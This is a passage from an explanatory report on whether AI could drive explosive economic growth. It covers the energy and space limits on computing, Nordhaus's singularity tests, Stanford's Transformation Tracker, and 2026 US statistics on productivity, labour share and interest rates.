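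Reversible chips must run more slowly to save energy, and at half speed it takes two chips to do the work of one. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000 and used about $3,000 of electricity over five years. Buying a second chip and running both at half speed would save at most $1,500 of that electricity. Electricity would have to become 20 times as expensive before the second chip paid for itself, unless reversible chips were much cheaper to make. Chips are now scarcer than energy, so reversible computing would save the more plentiful input by using more of the scarcer one. It would become attractive in an economy that could build chips easily but was short of power.

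Undoing steps takes energy too. *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing* (Thumann and Soloveichik, 2026) calculates the schedule that uses the least energy for a long computation with limited memory. The computer works reversibly for a stretch, erases one saved state, and starts again. The more energy an erasure takes relative to a reversible step, the longer the stretch should be. If an erasure takes less energy than a step, the computer should erase everything. A practical machine would probably combine reversible steps with erasures, so it would still give off heat.

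The technology is at an early stage. A test chip by the London company Vaire Computing used about 30 percent less energy than an ordinary chip doing the same calculation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. FirstPrinciples reports that Vaire aims to have a competitive product by 2027 or 2028, and that theoretical estimates of the possible gain reach 4,000-fold.

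*Classical Reversible Computation by Quantum Coherence* (Loss, 2026) proposes computing with the spins of single electrons, which might use less than the Landauer energy per operation. The device would run at 4 degrees above absolute zero, where even a perfect refrigerator needs 74 joules of work to remove one joule of heat, so cooling would cancel much of the gain.

### Computers in space

Google and SpaceX are among the companies that have proposed putting data centres in orbit. A solar panel in orbit can stay in constant sunlight above the atmosphere, so it would produce about 340 watts per square metre, more than eight times as much as the same panel on the ground. It would need no land, batteries or grid connection. Waste heat would go into space instead of warming the Earth.

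Getting rid of that heat takes large radiators, because there is no air or water to carry it away. A one-gigawatt data centre would need about 3 square kilometres of solar panels and more than 1 square kilometre of room-temperature radiators.

If a one-gigawatt data centre in space weighed 10 kilograms per kilowatt in total, which is very light for a spacecraft, it would weigh 10,000 tonnes. Launching it would cost $15 billion at $1,500 per kilogram, or $2 billion at $200. On the ground, a gigawatt of electricity costs about $700 million a year at $80 per megawatt-hour, so even the cheaper launch would cost as much as almost three years of power. Cheap energy alone is therefore a weak reason to build in space. A better reason is to avoid waiting several years for a grid connection, since a large data centre can earn billions of dollars a quarter.

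Radiation damages chips, and a technician can't easily replace a faulty one in orbit. Large AI systems also need very fast links between thousands of chips, which are harder to arrange among separate satellites. And orbit suits only digital work, since steel and food would still have to come from Earth.

In the much longer run, space offers far more energy than the Earth receives. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10^26 watts, enough for energy use to double 44 times from its present level. If the economy grew 30 percent a year without becoming more energy-efficient, it would need all the sunlight that reaches the Earth after 35 years and the Sun's entire output after 117.

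## What economic statistics show so far

Land and energy would limit growth only once the economy was many times its present size. If machines have begun to replace workers on a large scale, signs should appear well before then in statistics on output, wages and interest rates.

### What each view predicts

If machines can replace people throughout production, output grows with the number of machines, and most of the extra income goes to their owners. In the earlier example, where people initially produce 60 percent of output and machine output grows by 35 percent a year, labour's share of income falls to 53 percent after one year and 38 percent after three, while output per hour of human work rises steeply.

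Interest rates should rise too. New machines earn more when a shortage of workers no longer limits their use, so companies will pay more to borrow. People who expect to be much richer soon also have less reason to save, so they want a higher return for lending. Rearranging the Ramsey formula from the section on machine reproduction shows that, with θ at 1.5, this second effect raises the interest rate by 1.5 points for each extra percentage point of expected growth.

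If some essential tasks stay human, growth stays modest and capital's share of income need not rise, however plentiful machines become.

### Nordhaus's six tests

The Yale economist William Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, turned such predictions into tests, using American data up to about 2015. He defined a singularity as growth above 20 percent a year. In his model, the workforce is constant, machines get 10 percent more productive each year, and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1.25. Growth then keeps accelerating and becomes explosive after about 70 years. If the model describes the real economy, six things should be true:

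1. The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above one, since otherwise better machines eventually stop adding to output. His estimates for 1948 to 2014 ran from 0.66 to 1.12, depending on the method, so he called the result ambiguous.
2. Productivity growth rises, because fast-improving machines carry more and more weight in production. In fact it peaked in the 1950s and averaged only 1 percent a year from 2000 to 2014.
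3. Capital's share of income rises towards 100 percent. It did rise, by just under half a percentage point a year after 2000.
4. The capital stock, adjusted for quality, grows ever faster relative to output. The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960.
5. Computers, software and other information capital make up a growing part of the capital stock. They did, mainly because of software and research, while the share of computers themselves had recently fallen.
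6. If official statistics understate progress in information technology, productivity surges in the industries that use it. An airline with better computers than the statisticians realise would seem to carry more passengers with the same inputs. Nordhaus found no general surge of this kind.

He extended the two positive trends in a straight line. Capital's share would reach 80 percent, the level at which growth in his model passes 20 percent, in 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to reach the same share of the capital stock. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

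Nordhaus also found that, across 89 categories of American consumption since 1929, spending tended to shift slightly away from the goods whose prices fell fastest. This is the direction Baumol's argument predicts, but the shift slowed consumption growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

The tests are only as reliable as the model behind them. *Failed Singularity Model*, a short commentary on Overcoming Bias, points out that other models of a singularity are possible and calls for one that fits the data better.

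### Stanford's Transformation Tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now runs an updated version of Nordhaus's exercise, using twelve U.S. indicators. It keeps his tests of productivity growth, the capital share and information capital, and drops the other three.

It dropped two of those for lack of data. Estimates of the elasticity of substitution are hard to keep current and interpret, and nobody regularly publishes figures for output missing from the national accounts, although the lab plans to add some from its own research. It dropped the ratio of capital to output because explosive growth could move it either way. Investors might accumulate chips long before those chips add much to output, which would raise the ratio. But in the AK model, fast growth requires capital that quickly produces output equal to its own value, so a takeoff would eventually lower the ratio, contrary to Nordhaus's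 fourth test.

The ratings in the July 2026 update were:

| Evidence of transformation | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | capital share of income; software and research as a share of business capital |
| Mild | real interest rates; information-processing equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and research; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | growth in output, total factor productivity, labour productivity and energy use; two measures of capital's share along the supply chain |

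None of the indicators in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) pointed away from transformation, but the lab saw no decisive evidence of it. The lab counted four mild ratings, up from three in May.

To set its thresholds, the lab fits a trend to each series up to 2019, usually starting in 1997. It then simulates many alternative histories in which the series stops trending in 2010 and stays around that year's level, with similar random ups and downs. The rating is mild if the latest one-year average is higher than at least 80 percent of the simulated values, and strong if higher than at least 95 percent. An indicator in the bottom fifth would count as evidence against a transformation.

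By chance, a fifth of the twelve indicators, or two to three, should be rated mild or strong. Six were, but several of them measure much the same thing. The method also counts old trends as evidence, because a series that keeps rising as it did before 2010 will end up above simulations that stay flat. The lab chose this method because it regards a persistent trend as informative. Both strong ratings went to series that were rising long before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, so they are weak evidence about AI in particular.

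### Capital's share along the supply chain

The lab's most direct test of whether production still needs people is the network-adjusted capital share. This is the part of each dollar spent on a product that goes to owners of capital anywhere in the supply chain. The table shows a made-up example for a robot that sells for $100.

| Stage | Sales | Paid to suppliers | Paid to workers | Paid to owners of capital |
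|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot factory | $100 | $60 | $10 | $30 |
| Parts maker | $60 | $20 | $25 | $15 |
| Metal producer | $20 | – | $12 | $8 |
| Whole chain | | | $47 | $53 |

The factory looks highly automated because capital receives $30 of the $40 that stays there, or 75 percent. Across the whole chain, capital receives only 53 percent. If the factory replaced its last workers with machines at the same cost, capital's share would rise to 100 percent at the factory but only to 63 percent across the chain.

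A network-adjusted share of 100 percent would mean that no company in the chain, from the mine onwards, paid anyone to work. If no one were paid to make the machines and buildings used at each stage either, robots and factories could produce more robots and factories without human labour, as the AK model assumes. A share of 100 percent for bottled water alone wouldn't be enough, because people might still build the bottling machines.

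In the July update, capital's share of income in American electronics was flat or falling slightly. The highest share in any industry was also flat, and below a peak it reached earlier this century. Capital's share hasn't risen, even though a chip shortage could raise it without any automation, because a supplier's monopoly profits count as income from capital.

### The latest official figures

US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). In *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, Brown (2026) attributes part of this growth to spending on AI. But one quarter is a poor guide. Brown also reports growth of 4 percent in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2 percent in the fourth.

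Productivity growth is less erratic over longer periods. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose by 2.4 percent in the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It has grown by 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle and 2.2 percent since 1947. Growth has therefore recovered from its slow pace in the 2010s to about its long-run average, and part of that recovery came before AI was much use to businesses.

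Productivity growth has been uneven. Output per hour in non-financial corporations rose by 5.0 percent over the year, which is very fast. In manufacturing, which would have to expand enormously for robots to build robots, output per hour fell by 0.1 percent. Investment is also uneven. Econbrowser's *Interest Sensitive and Insensitive Investment and the Two Speed Economy* (2026) finds that business investment unrelated to AI is below its recent peak. By contrast, in Binder's simulation of an automated economy, output of machinery and metals doubles within months.

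Labour's share of business output was 52.7 percent in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

Employment figures show a clear change only among the young. In payroll data from 25,000 firms, the Stanford lab finds that since ChatGPT's release, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has shrunk by 3.8 percent a year in the jobs most exposed to AI and grown by 2.0 percent a year in the least exposed. But this age group made up only 7.4 percent of the workers in the sample, and across all ages, employment in the most exposed jobs grew by 1.1 percent a year. Other researchers attribute the decline in junior hiring to remote work, or find that some of it began before ChatGPT's release.

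### Rising interest rates

In early December, ten-year US government bonds yielded 2.90 percent a year above expected inflation, compared with 1.85 percent twelve months earlier and typically about 1.1 percent since 2003 (Vizer, *10-Year Treasury Yield History*, 2026). The yield had averaged 2.18 percent in June, just before the tracker's July update (St. Louis Fed, *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity*, 2026), so the mild rating for interest rates could well become a strong one.

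Even so, the rise is tiny compared with what explosive growth would cause. If expected growth explained all of the 1.05 points, the Ramsey formula with θ at 1.5 would imply that investors have raised their forecast of annual growth by about 0.7 points. Investors who expected 30 percent annual growth throughout the next decade would want a real return above 45 percent a year.

AI may have little to do with high long-term interest rates. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames large government deficits. When AI shares fell sharply in early November on fears of tighter rules for data centres, long-term rates barely moved, although the prospect of less AI investment should have lowered them. One week is weak evidence, and tighter rules could delay data centres without changing what investors expect from AI in the long run. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing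 interest rates?* (2026) concludes that data-centre investment pushes rates up, but that weaker housing investment offsets this for now.

### Why capital's share might be rising

The record-low labour share fits the prediction of a takeoff better than any other statistic, but it is falling far too slowly for one. In the example where machine output grows by 35 percent, labour's share falls by about 7 percentage points in the first year. The annual change Nordhaus measured after 2000 was about a fifteenth of that. Income other than pay is now 47.3 percent of business output. At the rate Nordhaus measured, it would reach 80 percent in about 70 years, close to his original date of 2100.

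Several things besides automation can raise capital's share:

- **Housing.** National accounts treat a home as capital that produces rent, even when the owner lives in it. Higher rents therefore raise capital's share of the whole economy's income. The business figures leave out homes that people own and live in, so housing explains much less of the record low there.
- **Market power.** Suppose a company has sales of $100 and pays $60 of that in wages. If competition weakens and it raises prices by 20 percent without losing customers, wages fall from 60 to 50 percent of its sales, although it hasn't bought a single machine.
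- **Faster wear and obsolescence.** Capital income in these statistics includes the money that owners need to replace old equipment. Graphics chips lose value much faster than buildings, so a company that shifts from buildings to chips needs more income from its capital just to break even.
- **Blurred categories.** Some income that statisticians count as capital's is really pay for work, such as part of what the owner of a small business earns.

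Over the past year, non-financial corporations' profits per unit of output rose by 18.7 percent and their output per hour rose by 5.0 percent. Market power alone could explain the rise in profits but not the rise in productivity, since a company that only raises its prices doesn't produce more per hour. Automation could raise productivity, but a single year of data isn't enough to tell whether AI caused this increase.

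### Delays and missing output

If AI were already raising productivity on a large scale, the gains should appear first in the industries that can use it most. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), compares industries with high, medium and low exposure to AI. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed group, which includes finance and information, but the trends in all three groups have been fairly steady.

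Experiments find that AI helps people work faster. Soto and colleagues suggest that these gains don't reach the national figures because a faster programmer doesn't make a company more productive if its projects then wait for something else. Surveys also suggest that most companies using AI don't yet use it much. Productivity gains from earlier general-purpose technologies came years after the investment. In 1987, for example, Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

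Some gains from AI might never appear in the national accounts. Statisticians estimate the output of many services by dividing revenue by a price index. If AI lets a law firm cut the price of a contract from $1,000 to $100, and the firm sells twice as many, its output doubles but its revenue falls by 80 percent. Unless the price index captures the whole fall in price, the firm's measured output will rise by less than its actual output, or even fall.

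Nordhaus tried to estimate the maximum size of such errors. If a business buys technology that is better than the statistics show, the benefit still appears as higher productivity in whatever the business sells. The serious errors concern what consumers buy directly, which he put at about 2.5 percent of GDP for information technology. He calculated that understating productivity growth in this category by 10 percentage points a year would understate growth for the whole economy by 0.025 points, but the correct figure is 0.25 points, a tenth of 2.5. An error that large would matter when productivity is growing by about 2 percent a year, and free AI services may have made it larger since.

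Measurement error could not plausibly hide explosive growth. If output grew by 30 percent in a year and the national accounts recorded only 3 percent, they would miss about a fifth of that year's output.

### How early a takeoff would show

The statistics rule out explosive growth in the United States today and make it unlikely that machines have replaced people across whole supply chains. They are much weaker evidence about the future. In Trammell and Korinek's account of past automation, growth and capital's share of income stay steady until few human tasks remain or automation outpaces investment. People who expect explosive growth and people who expect lasting bottlenecks can therefore both predict ordinary statistics now.

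A takeoff could also have begun on a scale too small to notice. Suppose a fully automated sector makes up 0.1 percent of the economy and doubles every year, while everything else grows by 2 percent.

| Year | Automated sector's share of output | Growth of the whole economy that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| 6 | 5% | 4.8% |
| 8 | 18% | 12% |
| 10 | 46% | 31% |

Quarterly growth has swung so much since early 2025 that economists would probably not recognise the change in output figures until about the seventh year, three years before growth passed 30 percent. The network-adjusted capital share could show the change from the start, because this sector's share would be close to 100 percent. But statisticians would have to record the sector separately. If they included it in a broad industry such as electronics, data from ordinary factories would obscure the change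 for years.
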